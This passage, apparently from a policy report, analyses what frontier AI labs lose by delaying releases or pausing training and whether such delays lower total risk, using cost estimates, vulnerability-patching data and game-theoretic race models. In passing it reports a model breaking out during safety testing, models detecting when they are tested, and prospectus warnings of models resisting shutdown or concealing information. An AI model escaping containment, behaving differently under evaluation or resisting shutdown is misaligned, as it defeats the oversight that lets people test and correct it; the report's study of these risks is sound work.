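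The lab also loses revenue from customers who leave because of the delay. The low case assumes that the cancellation rate rises from 4 percent to 4.4 percent for one month, and the high case assumes that it doubles to 8 percent. Both assume that the extra customers who leave stay away for a year and would each have spent the average amount. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue is $67.8 billion.

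| Four-week delay | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at stake | $0.59 billion | $1.19 billion |
| Moves to the lab's older models | $0.29 billion | 0 |
| Postponed | $0.15 billion | 0 |
| Lost during the delay | $0.15 billion | $1.19 billion |
| Lost over the next year from departed customers | $0.27 billion | $2.71 billion |
| Total lost | $0.42 billion | $3.90 billion |

The total is between 0.6 and 5.8 percent of a year's revenue. In both cases, the lab loses more revenue from customers who stay away than from sales missed during the delay. The claim that a delay is costless therefore depends heavily on its second premise, that a lab earns most of the benefit of being ahead while it is still ahead. That premise is false if a delay drives away even a few percent of customers for a year.

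A lab could reach the high case by losing a single large customer. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, or 5 percent each on average. Such a loss is more likely if a rival releases an equal model during the delay, because customers could then switch to a better model than the lab currently offers.

Several of the assumptions could be wrong by a lot. The estimate applies shares of business spending on tokens to all of Anthropic's revenue, including consumer subscriptions. It also assumes that each customer's spending stays constant, but Sacra gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Losing a customer whose spending would have grown that fast costs far more than the table shows. The businesses that cancel are probably smaller than average, though.

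The 23 percent is probably too high for OpenAI, at least as a share of total revenue. O'Brien reports that only 40 percent of its sales in April came from businesses. Most of the rest presumably came from ChatGPT subscribers, who may care less about which model is newest.

Postponed revenue can also shrink while the lab waits. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. At that pace, a lab would earn about 8 percent less from selling the same tokens four weeks later. Part of the decline came from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of a new flagship may not fall as fast.

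### Idle computers

A lab pays for most of its computing power whether or not it releases anything. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A four-week delay would end before a cancellation took effect, so if all that capacity stood idle, Anthropic would waste about $1.15 billion.

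During a release delay, though, the lab can use the computing capacity to run its existing models or train the next one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that expensive short-term capacity took Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. If withholding a model had let Anthropic rent less of this capacity, the savings would have offset some of the lost sales.

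A training pause is more likely to leave machines idle, because a large run uses many connected chips at once. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million. OpenAI's loss during its August pause was probably different, since it stopped only some of its work.

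The cost of idle machines stops growing when work resumes, but the lab cannot recover the lost computing time. If it needed that time to train its next model, that model will be late too.

### Staff

Employees who leave during a delay are a lasting loss, especially if they take their knowledge to a rival. People who train frontier models have the most reason to leave when a lab stops training, since they may have little to do and much of their pay may be in shares whose value depends on the lab's success. They have less reason to leave when the lab only delays a release, because their work continues.

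A lab can reduce this risk by planning other work in advance. Engineers who maintain servers or clean data can continue much as before, and researchers can move to safety projects if the lab has some ready. Paying people more in cash and less in shares would also make a pause less threatening to them, though it would cost the lab more.

The departures at OpenAI don't show how many people leave because of a delay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) notes that senior executives were leaving in late August, during the Astra delay. But the delay followed a serious security failure, and it is at least as plausible that more people would have left without the pause as that the pause drove the executives out. No public data separates resignations over a delay from resignations over the risks that led to it.

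### Investors

In the one clear case where investors could have punished a lab for withholding a model, the lab's valuation rose. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. By 28 May, seven weeks after it began withholding Mythos, it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors may even have taken the restriction as a sign of how capable the model was. But revenue was also growing very fast, so the higher valuation doesn't show that they were indifferent to the delay.

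Investors have reacted badly to slower growth. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling in early December to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. Slowing revenue was one possible reason. The trouble came three months after Astra's release and followed a quarter of rapid growth, so the delay probably didn't cause it.

A small drop in investors' expectations can reduce a lab's value by more than all the sales it loses to a delay. After news of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent, according to Mowshowitz. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic went public in November, 4 percent is $60 billion, more than 15 times the high estimate for a four-week delay. The loss stays on paper unless the lab has to sell shares at the lower price. Investors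 might forgive a delay that ended on schedule with a strong model, but the loss could last if they concluded that the lab would keep falling behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have enough cash to survive a short delay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so even the high estimate would use up less than 3 percent. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, although The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. A long pause would be harder to afford. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, and it needs growing sales to pay for them.

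Anthropic has also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Sacra adds that the prospectus covers models that resist shutdown or conceal information, and that stronger safeguards may delay releases. Shareholders who bought after reading this should be less surprised by a delay. Because Anthropic's shares now trade every day, researchers will be able to measure directly how investors respond to its next delay, which they could not do for any delay in the summer of 2026.

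### Slower research

How much a delay slows a lab's research depends on what the lab holds back. If it withholds a model only from the public, its researchers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the successor. Research may even speed up, because the lab can use computers that would otherwise have served customers. But the lab loses the chance to learn from how customers use the model during that time.

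If the lab also keeps the model from its own staff, they have to go on working with the previous one. Suppose that the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does. Over a restriction of d weeks, the lab then loses

weeks of progress lost = d × (1 − 1/g)

The table applies this to four weeks, with illustrative values of g.

| What the lab holds back | Progress lost in four weeks |
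|---|---|
| Public release only | None directly |
| Internal use, if the new model makes research 10 percent faster | 0.4 weeks |
| Internal use, if the new model makes research twice as fast | 2 weeks |
| All training and research | 4 weeks |

The formula compares the new model with the one before it, whereas most published figures compare working with AI to working without it. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey of 130 employees, reported by Quartz, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without. Taken at face value, that would mean Anthropic would lose three of every four weeks of progress if it banned AI completely, which nobody proposes. People are also unreliable judges of their own productivity, and more output doesn't necessarily mean faster research progress.

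Anthropic also found that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, which is about 30 percent growth a quarter if the pace was steady. If the model that a lab withholds from its staff provides one quarter's improvement, and progress depends entirely on writing code, four weeks without it would set the lab back about 0.9 weeks. If coding is half the work and the other half does not speed up, the loss is closer to 0.5 weeks. Both estimates assume that all the extra code is useful and attribute the whole increase to the models, so they are probably too high for 2026 up to that quarter.

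By this estimate, restricting internal use for a month would set a lab back a few days, while pausing all training would set it back the whole month. OpenAI's partial pause in August fell between the two.

It is harder to tell whether a lab that loses a few weeks stays a few weeks behind or falls further behind. Anthropic expects lost weeks to matter a great deal. Quartz quotes its warning that if someone secretly breaks a pause, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", and that its business will lose to rivals without it. OpenAI similarly writes that its advantages "compound", as better models and cheaper computing open up more work for customers.

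This could happen in two ways. In the first, AI speeds up every lab's research as its models improve. A lab that follows the same path as its rival four weeks later stays four weeks behind, but the gap in capability grows because each week brings more progress. At the frontier's usual rate, four weeks of progress amounts to about 1.2 points on the ECI. If progress were twice as fast, it would amount to about 2.4 points, and customers would notice the difference more.

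In the second case, the leader gains something that the follower then lacks. For example, it might use its extra revenue to buy scarce chips or attract the best researchers. The follower's research would then be slower than the leader's was at the same stage, and a four-week lag could grow to six or eight weeks. This is the more serious threat to a lab that pauses, because the lab cannot count on resuming its old schedule.

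So far, there is little sign in the release record that either effect is strong enough to keep rivals from catching up. Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model of similar general capability two months later, and Meta closed most of a 20-month gap with a single release. If a few weeks with a better internal model were enough to gain a lasting lead, some lab should have gained one by now.

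But the followers also use AI in their research, so their quick catch-up doesn't show that AI adds little to research. AI may be speeding up all the labs while giving the leader only a small extra advantage. These comparisons also predate the summer of 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February, which may be an early sign that conditions are changing.

OpenAI's August pause, the most recent test of a delay's effects, did not stop it from producing a successor quickly. It released GPT-6.2 about ten weeks after Astra. Some early testers disliked the new model and preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for coding. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the lost training time contributed to their reaction, or whether OpenAI would have released the same model a few weeks earlier without the pause.

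## Whether one lab's delay lowers the total risk

The claim that delay is futile rests on a rival's model being a full substitute for the one a lab holds back. That is roughly true for some misuse by customers, but not for accidents inside the delaying lab. For loss of control over self-improving AI, it depends on whether the first lab to build it affects the risk more than the least careful lab does.

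### Misuse by customers

An attacker who can't get one lab's model can turn to another's, so a rival's release can end the benefit of a delay after R weeks. It ends the benefit completely only if attackers can always get what they want from the rival's model. Let p be an attacker's chance of getting past the delaying lab's safeguards, and q the chance of getting past the rival's. Once the rival has released, the lab's own release matters only if the attacker fails with the rival's model. If the two chances are independent, the release adds

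added risk = p × (1 − q)

The table gives the result when p is 10 percent.

| Rival's safeguards | q | Risk the lab's release adds |
|---|---|---|
| None, or easy to remove | 100% | 0 points |
| Weak | 50% | 5 points |
| As good as the lab's own | 10% | 9 points |

If the rival protects its model equally well, the lab's release still adds nine-tenths of the risk it would have added with no rival on the market. The figure is lower if the same jailbreak works on both models. Still, to conclude that waiting has become pointless, a lab has to know how well the rival's safeguards work as well as how capable its model is.

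Restricting Mythos mainly denied hackers help with exploiting flaws rather than finding them. By June 2026, some open-source models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for about $2,000 each, Mythos could write attacks that give an intruder more control over a Windows computer. Given AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, attackers probably had to wait months for a model without safeguards that could do the same.

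### What defenders can do in a few weeks

A delay helps most if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws, and the months after the Mythos Preview announcement show how fast they can work. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 large software companies and open-source organisations. Before the announcement, the most they had disclosed in a month was about 490. They disclosed about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes some of the rise to better AI tools, but notes that more people may also have been looking for bugs.

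Companies usually disclose a flaw once they have a fix, so this was probably a real surge in repairs. But it was still growing in the fourth month. A four-week delay from 7 April would have ended in early May, before most of the repairs.

Progress was slower in open-source software, where maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 fixes. That is about 23 fixes a week between the two dates, so four more weeks of delay would have allowed about 90 more. Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a fix grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them.

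VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had fixed, 15 more than in early September. A further 4,866 were waiting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed", whereas Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report.

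The larger count of fixed flaws kept rising in the autumn. In September, Garrity (2026) quoted it as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a rise of 208 over the two months in which the ledger added 15. The ledger's apparent standstill was therefore probably due to record-keeping. By either count, though, maintainers had fixed at most an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

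Human review is the bottleneck, or "the rate limiting step", as Anthropic calls it. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which shifts the work to them without reducing it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lead maintainer of curl had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity.

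The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude considered 91.5 percent critical or high-severity, while maintainers considered only 51.3 percent that serious. Maintainers would also have fixed some flaws without Anthropic's help, since Garrity found 18 that they had fixed before Anthropic reported them. However, these counts exclude flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, and those fixes may have protected more people than all the open-source fixes together.

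A published fix protects only those who install it. IT teams often have to test a fix and then take systems offline to install it, and Axios notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. If they have a model that can exploit a new flaw within hours, they may attack before most users have updated. A delay that keeps such a model from attackers is therefore especially useful just after a wave of fixes, when many users haven't installed them yet.

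Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction on Mythos prevented. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, but VulnCheck suspects that few of them were useful to attackers. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has been sceptical of the project from the start, but Anthropic has published nothing that would settle the question.

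### Accidents inside the lab

If a lab's own model breaks out during training or testing, it can do harm whether or not a rival has released an equal one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said after the Hugging Face break-in that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The risks from different labs add up. If three labs each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 5.9 percent. If one lab halves its own risk, the total falls to 4.9 percent, even if the others change nothing.

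A release delay lowers this risk only if the lab uses the time to make its own work safer. A delay can also raise the risk. The Hugging Face break-in happened during safety testing, so more weeks of the same testing in the same environment would have created more opportunities for an escape. A lab that delays a release to do more testing has to secure the test environment first.

When it has done so, extra time could make a large difference to outside testers. The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and a tester can manage 2,000 runs a day. The tester has a 45 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once in three days, and an over 98 percent chance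 in three weeks.

A delay doesn't automatically give outside testers more time. Apollo had only three days with a nearly final Astra, although OpenAI had held the model back for weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". That makes it hard for testers to demand more time.

Even with enough time, testers would face other problems. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so running the same detectable test for three more weeks teaches testers little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Realistic hacking tests are also expensive. For one such test, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

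A test just before release comes too late to prevent accidents that happen inside the lab before then, so some evaluators want to test models during training. That would catch problems before the lab's staff came to depend on the model, and it wouldn't require delaying the release.

### Loss of control: the first lab or the least careful one

For recursive self-improvement, a training pause or a limit on internal use is the delay that matters. Whether such a delay lowers the total risk depends on what happens after the first lab achieves self-improvement.

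The effect of one lab's delay on the total risk depends on whether the first lab to build a vastly superhuman system can use it to protect everyone from later ones. If it can, the total risk depends on how careful that lab is. A careful leader lowers the risk by pausing while it stays ahead, but may raise it if the pause lets a reckless rival overtake it. If the first lab can't protect everyone, every lab's system stays dangerous regardless of which came first. The least careful lab may then cause most of the risk, and a careful lab that pauses removes only its own share.

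*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares the two possibilities in a model of two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The probabilities come from an illustrative scenario in which a full-speed race is extremely dangerous, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values.

| What the countries do | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both stay dangerous until they finish |
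|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | – |
| Only the leader pauses, 12 months | 29% | – |
| Both pause, 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause, 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the danger ends when the first country finishes development, the leader can reduce the risk almost as much by pausing alone for a year as both countries can by pausing together. A longer pause would let the follower overtake it. If each country remains dangerous until it finishes, the probability of catastrophe is 79 percent even with a joint pause of two years. In that case, the follower still goes on to develop the most dangerous systems, and Gan assumes that it accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader.

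Gan explicitly assumes that the danger ends when the first system arrives, which would require something like a defensive intervention by the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this assumption: catastrophic risks are not limited to a single event, and someone could misuse even a well-aligned system long after the first one exists.

Leapfrogging is another reason to doubt that one lab's delay lowers the total risk. If rivals are seven weeks behind, the first lab has about seven weeks to make everyone safe before the next system arrives. It could do so only if its lead grew very quickly or it found a way to stop the others. With several labs this close together, stopping the others seems more realistic. In that case, a careful lab's pause removes some of the risk but leaves most of it.

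*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, in which three labs each contribute a third of the hazard. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule drastically slows all three, it falls to about 6 percent. If only one lab slowed to that pace and its rivals did not react, the chance would be about 61 percent by the model's formula, so the lab would achieve about a fifth of the reduction that the common rule does. Gan finds that rivals partly slow down too when one lab holds back a lot, which makes the reduction somewhat larger than a fifth. But this lab would be slowing its research for years, so a pause of a few weeks would achieve far less.

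How the lab uses the pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a pause in which the lab learns nothing. If computing power doesn't grow during the pause, the lab only prolongs exposure to the model it already has. If computing power does grow, the lab then moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages and so spends less time in each. In the paper's model, a pause that begins before month 12.8 of the rapid final period of AI development lowers the risk, and a later one raises it. The benefit also disappears if moving faster is itself dangerous enough. A lab that stops training late in that period with no safety work to do could therefore raise the risk, even if no rival overtook it.

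### Whether a delay slows rivals down

A delay can lengthen R by preventing distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Suppose that a share s of a rival's progress comes from distilling the leader's newest model. While the leader withholds it, the rival loses s weeks of progress for every week of delay:

new catch-up lag = R + s × d

This holds as long as the leader releases before the rival catches up. If R is 7 weeks, s is 30 percent and the delay is 4 weeks, the rival catches up in week 8.2 instead of week 7, so the delay shortens the leader's lead by only 2.8 weeks. If the leader never releases, the rival needs 7 / (1 − 0.3) = 10 weeks to catch up, so the longest useful delay grows from 7 weeks to 10.

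No public data show how large s is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the country that is behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader through all channels, not only distillation. Gan derived this share from two assumptions instead of measuring it: that the follower is six months behind, and that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it approaches the leader's level.

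For OpenAI and Anthropic, s is probably much smaller, because each has often had its next model largely finished when the other released one, and a delay by one lab can't slow down a model the other has already built. Distillation probably matters more for open-weight developers, which are months behind. Slowing them down could be valuable, because they can copy a closed model's abilities without copying its safeguards. A delay by the leader may also postpone the first poorly protected equivalent, but only until another lab releases an equally good model that the followers can copy instead.

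A delay can also change what rivals do. They might hurry to release while the leader has nothing new, or use the reduced pressure to test for longer. According to the 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that a release speeds up the race and weakens safety standards. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait any longer.

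This was a forecast, and nobody can test it because GPT-4 did not come out in the autumn of 2023. It also concerned a lab with an unusually long lead, so no rival had an equal model that could restart the race during the extra six months. In 2026, a rival could have released one within weeks.

Theory doesn't settle how rivals would respond to one lab's delay. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the reward for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up when it is comparatively small. Under the paper's main assumptions, they don't change their speed.

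The Astra delay doesn't show whether one lab's delay lowers the total risk either. Anthropic paused training that summer after its own security incidents, so the pause may not have been a response to OpenAI's delay. Other labs released updates in the week of Astra's launch, but they might have hurried, waited for OpenAI, or kept to their schedules.

### A pause as a warning

Even if a lone pause does little directly, it might persuade governments and other labs to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revised safety policy, doubts this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but also can't convince others that they are dangerous, and he expects labs to stay there for a long time. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse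 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky thinks a lab that paused in the grey zone would seem to be crying wolf. Its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit, and some close behind would see the pause as an opportunity. He also argues that a lab has more influence when it is winning, much as a chess player with the better position is more credible when offering a draw. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

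Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more optimistic about what a pause would signal. Writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, they argue that a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have "galvanized action" on the underlying coordination problem. They think a report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

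The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Both sides also accept that voluntary action by one lab can't solve the problem. They differ over how an audience would react to a pause that has not happened, so neither side has direct evidence.

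OpenAI's delay of Astra is the closest test, but the Hugging Face break-in had already put the company outside the grey zone. Few people dismissed the delay as alarmism, which fits Karnofsky's view that the reaction depends on the evidence. The delay also shows that a lab can slow down without looking deluded.

It is less clear whether the delay led anyone to act. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and audits, but it includes no penalties and does not limit how fast labs may develop AI. The break-in could have led to such an accord even if the lab had not delayed the release.

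How convincing a delay is as a warning also depends on how much the lab gives up. If a lab gives up almost nothing by waiting two weeks, the wait is weak evidence that it is worried, because an unworried lab could easily do the same for publicity. A pause of several months would be more convincing because the lab would give up more, which is also why it would be reluctant to pause that long. The claim that short delays sacrifice almost nothing therefore weakens the case for them as warnings, even where it strengthens the case for them as safety measures.

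### When every lab points to its rivals

A lab can accept that its model is dangerous and still argue for releasing it, on the grounds that rivals' models would cause the harm anyway. Each lab may be right that its own release adds little risk, but if all of them reason this way, none will hold back.

Suppose three labs each have a model that gives an attacker an independent 20 percent chance of success. If all three release, the attacker's chance of success is 48.8 percent. If one lab holds back, the chance falls to 36 percent, so each lab can say that its release adds only 12.8 points. Those three contributions add up to 38.4 points, which leaves 10.4 points of the total risk that no lab takes responsibility for. The gap is larger when the models are closer substitutes. If any one model were enough to guarantee success, each lab's marginal risk would be zero while the total risk was 100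 percent.

The argument can also raise the accepted level of risk over time. If every lab allows its next model to be 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the accepted risk grows by 63 percent in ten releases, although each increase looks small.

A lab can also easily skew this calculation in its favor. Williams and Freund warn that if a lab has promised to pause unless its marginal risk is small, it has a reason to argue that its contribution was small "even when it wasn't". The lab knows little about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, so outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Anthropic's revised policy requires its board to approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, but the board is part of the company that wants to release the model.

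Anthropic has now committed to publishing the total risk next to the marginal risk in its regular risk reports. If all three labs in the example did this, each would report a marginal risk of 12.8 points and a total risk of 48.8 percent, and readers could see that each lab's small contribution was part of a large shared risk. This wouldn't give any lab a reason to stop, but governments could see how much they would lower the risk by stopping all three.

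The marginal-risk argument is sound when an equally capable, poorly protected model is already available. Anthropic had a good case in June, when it found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit that had alarmed the government. The argument is much weaker when a lab uses it to justify releasing first. The lab adds the full risk from the day of its release, while the harm that rivals would have caused anyway can only be predicted, because they have not released their models yet.

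## What game theory says about delaying alone and pausing together

If every lab expects its rivals to release anyway, each has a reason to release first, even when all of them would rather wait. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds and when labs would do better to keep to a joint pause. Its models of races give very different estimates of what a lab loses by delaying, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the racers can win and how long a lead lasts.

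### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus s, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

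The model doesn't include time, but a safety delay can be treated as a precaution that lowers a team's score. Suppose that two teams both choose s = 0.8 and that e is 0.5. A team whose capability is 0.2 ahead can give up 0.1 of its score and still win, so it loses nothing by delaying. If the teams are level, each wins half the time and expects 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. A team that then slows down even slightly is certain to come second and expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is a third less.

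The same jump tempts level teams to cut their precautions, since a tiny cut turns a half chance of winning into a certain win. The other team responds with a cut of its own, and so on until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the winner's level of precaution is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

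To overtake a leader that chooses s, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success would be the same number. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader were any more cautious, the second team would do better by overtaking. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 lets the leader choose s = 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2 and leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

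If one of two equally capable teams permanently gives up 0.1 of its capability, its rival can adopt a precaution level of 0.2, and the team that fell back has an expected payoff of 0.1 instead of zero. A lone delay can therefore help even the team that delays, because it removes the reason for both to be reckless. But this works only if the team can't make up the lost ground later, since the leader would otherwise still have to guard against its catching up.

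The next table gives the chance of disaster by Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capability, because a team that doesn't know whether a rival is close has less reason to cut corners. Frontier labs are closest to the case in the last column, since they can test each other's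 models on release, though they can't see unreleased ones.

In Gan's model of three labs, racing labs get through the final period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69. Each lab races partly because it bears only some of the risk it creates and partly because it wants to win. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent in a scenario with less risk. These figures partly reflect Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research.

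### Races in which the lead changes hands

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a small head start decides a race. In the case it considers, one firm could profit from pursuing a patent alone, but two firms would lose money if both pursued it to the end. If the follower can never get ahead, even the smallest head start makes it quit immediately, an outcome called preemption. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the rival does, so the follower has no reason to spend anything.

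Preemption fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. If the research has two stages, a firm that is behind may get lucky and complete the first stage before its rival. A follower can also sprint and draw level before the leader reacts if firms see each other's progress only after a delay.

In the version with secrecy, a firm can take one step towards the invention in each round or pay more to take two. The two firms split the expected prize if they finish together with equal progress. Suppose that the prize is worth 90, a single step costs 4, a double step costs 10, and the rival has three steps left. The paper's solution then gives these values:

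| Position | Expected profit | Lost by falling back one step |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | 86 | 6 |
| One step ahead | 80 | 55 |
| Level | 25 | 25 |
| One step behind | 0 | 0 |

A firm two steps ahead has only one step left and can take it cheaply, because its rival has given up. A firm one step ahead can finish with one sprint. If the firms are level, both sprint for two rounds, and each spends 20 for a 50% chance at the prize. A firm therefore loses little by delaying if it is well ahead or already behind, but a great deal if it is level or barely in front, as labs that keep overtaking each other usually are.

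But in this model a firm two steps behind quits, whereas xAI and Meta stayed in the race when they were many months behind. Either they expect to leapfrog the leaders, or they can earn enough without being first. Both explanations suggest that the labs are not simply competing in a single race with one finish line.

A long series of races doesn't guarantee leapfrogging either. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied two firms that choose when to adopt a succession of new technologies. If the firms compete fiercely on price, the same firm adopts every new technology first, and the effort to stay ahead uses up all its profits. This result may not hold for AI labs, because their models differ in more than price and many customers pay for several. Still, most changes at the top of the ECI were one OpenAI model replacing another, so it is plausible that one lab would take most of the turns.

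### When to release

A lab also has to choose when a model is good enough to sell. Waiting improves the model, but the first lab to release may win more customers. Each lab would like to release just before the other, so the planned date moves earlier until rushing has used up the whole advantage of being first, and being first is worth no more than being second. Economists call this rent equalization.

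*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the idea to two labs. In the main example, the first lab to release permanently gets 70 percent of the market. A lab without a rival would release at time 2.40, in the model's arbitrary units, when its AI system has reached 91 percent of its potential quality. With a rival, the first release comes at time 0.38, when the system has reached only 32 percent of its potential quality.

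Qi concludes that both labs release at this early date, but that is inconsistent with the paper's own payoffs. Releasing together would give each lab 0.15. If one lab releases first and the other waits until 2.40, each gets 0.21, so one lab should rush while the other waits. Qi's most striking result, that compulsory waiting periods lead to worse models, doesn't follow either. Under the paper's equations, the labs would declare their models finished on the same date as before and release them later.

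With the first of these errors corrected, the model supports the claim that a lab loses nothing by waiting, provided that its rival is sure to rush and the lab then releases a much better product. Both labs would do better if neither rushed. Releasing together at time 2.40 would give each a payoff of 0.36, about two-thirds more, but either could then get 0.50 by releasing slightly earlier. Qi argues that voluntary commitments can solve this problem, but assumes that a lab can't break them, which is the point in doubt.

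A lab can also avoid the choice between releasing and waiting by giving defenders its model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab, a defender and an attacker. Defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to exploit a flaw, so the same model speeds up attackers more. Early release to defenders offsets that advantage, and was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the sampled cases. This is weak evidence about how a lab under competition would choose, because the inputs came from language models acting as a panel of experts and the game includes no rival lab.

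### How long a lost lead lasts

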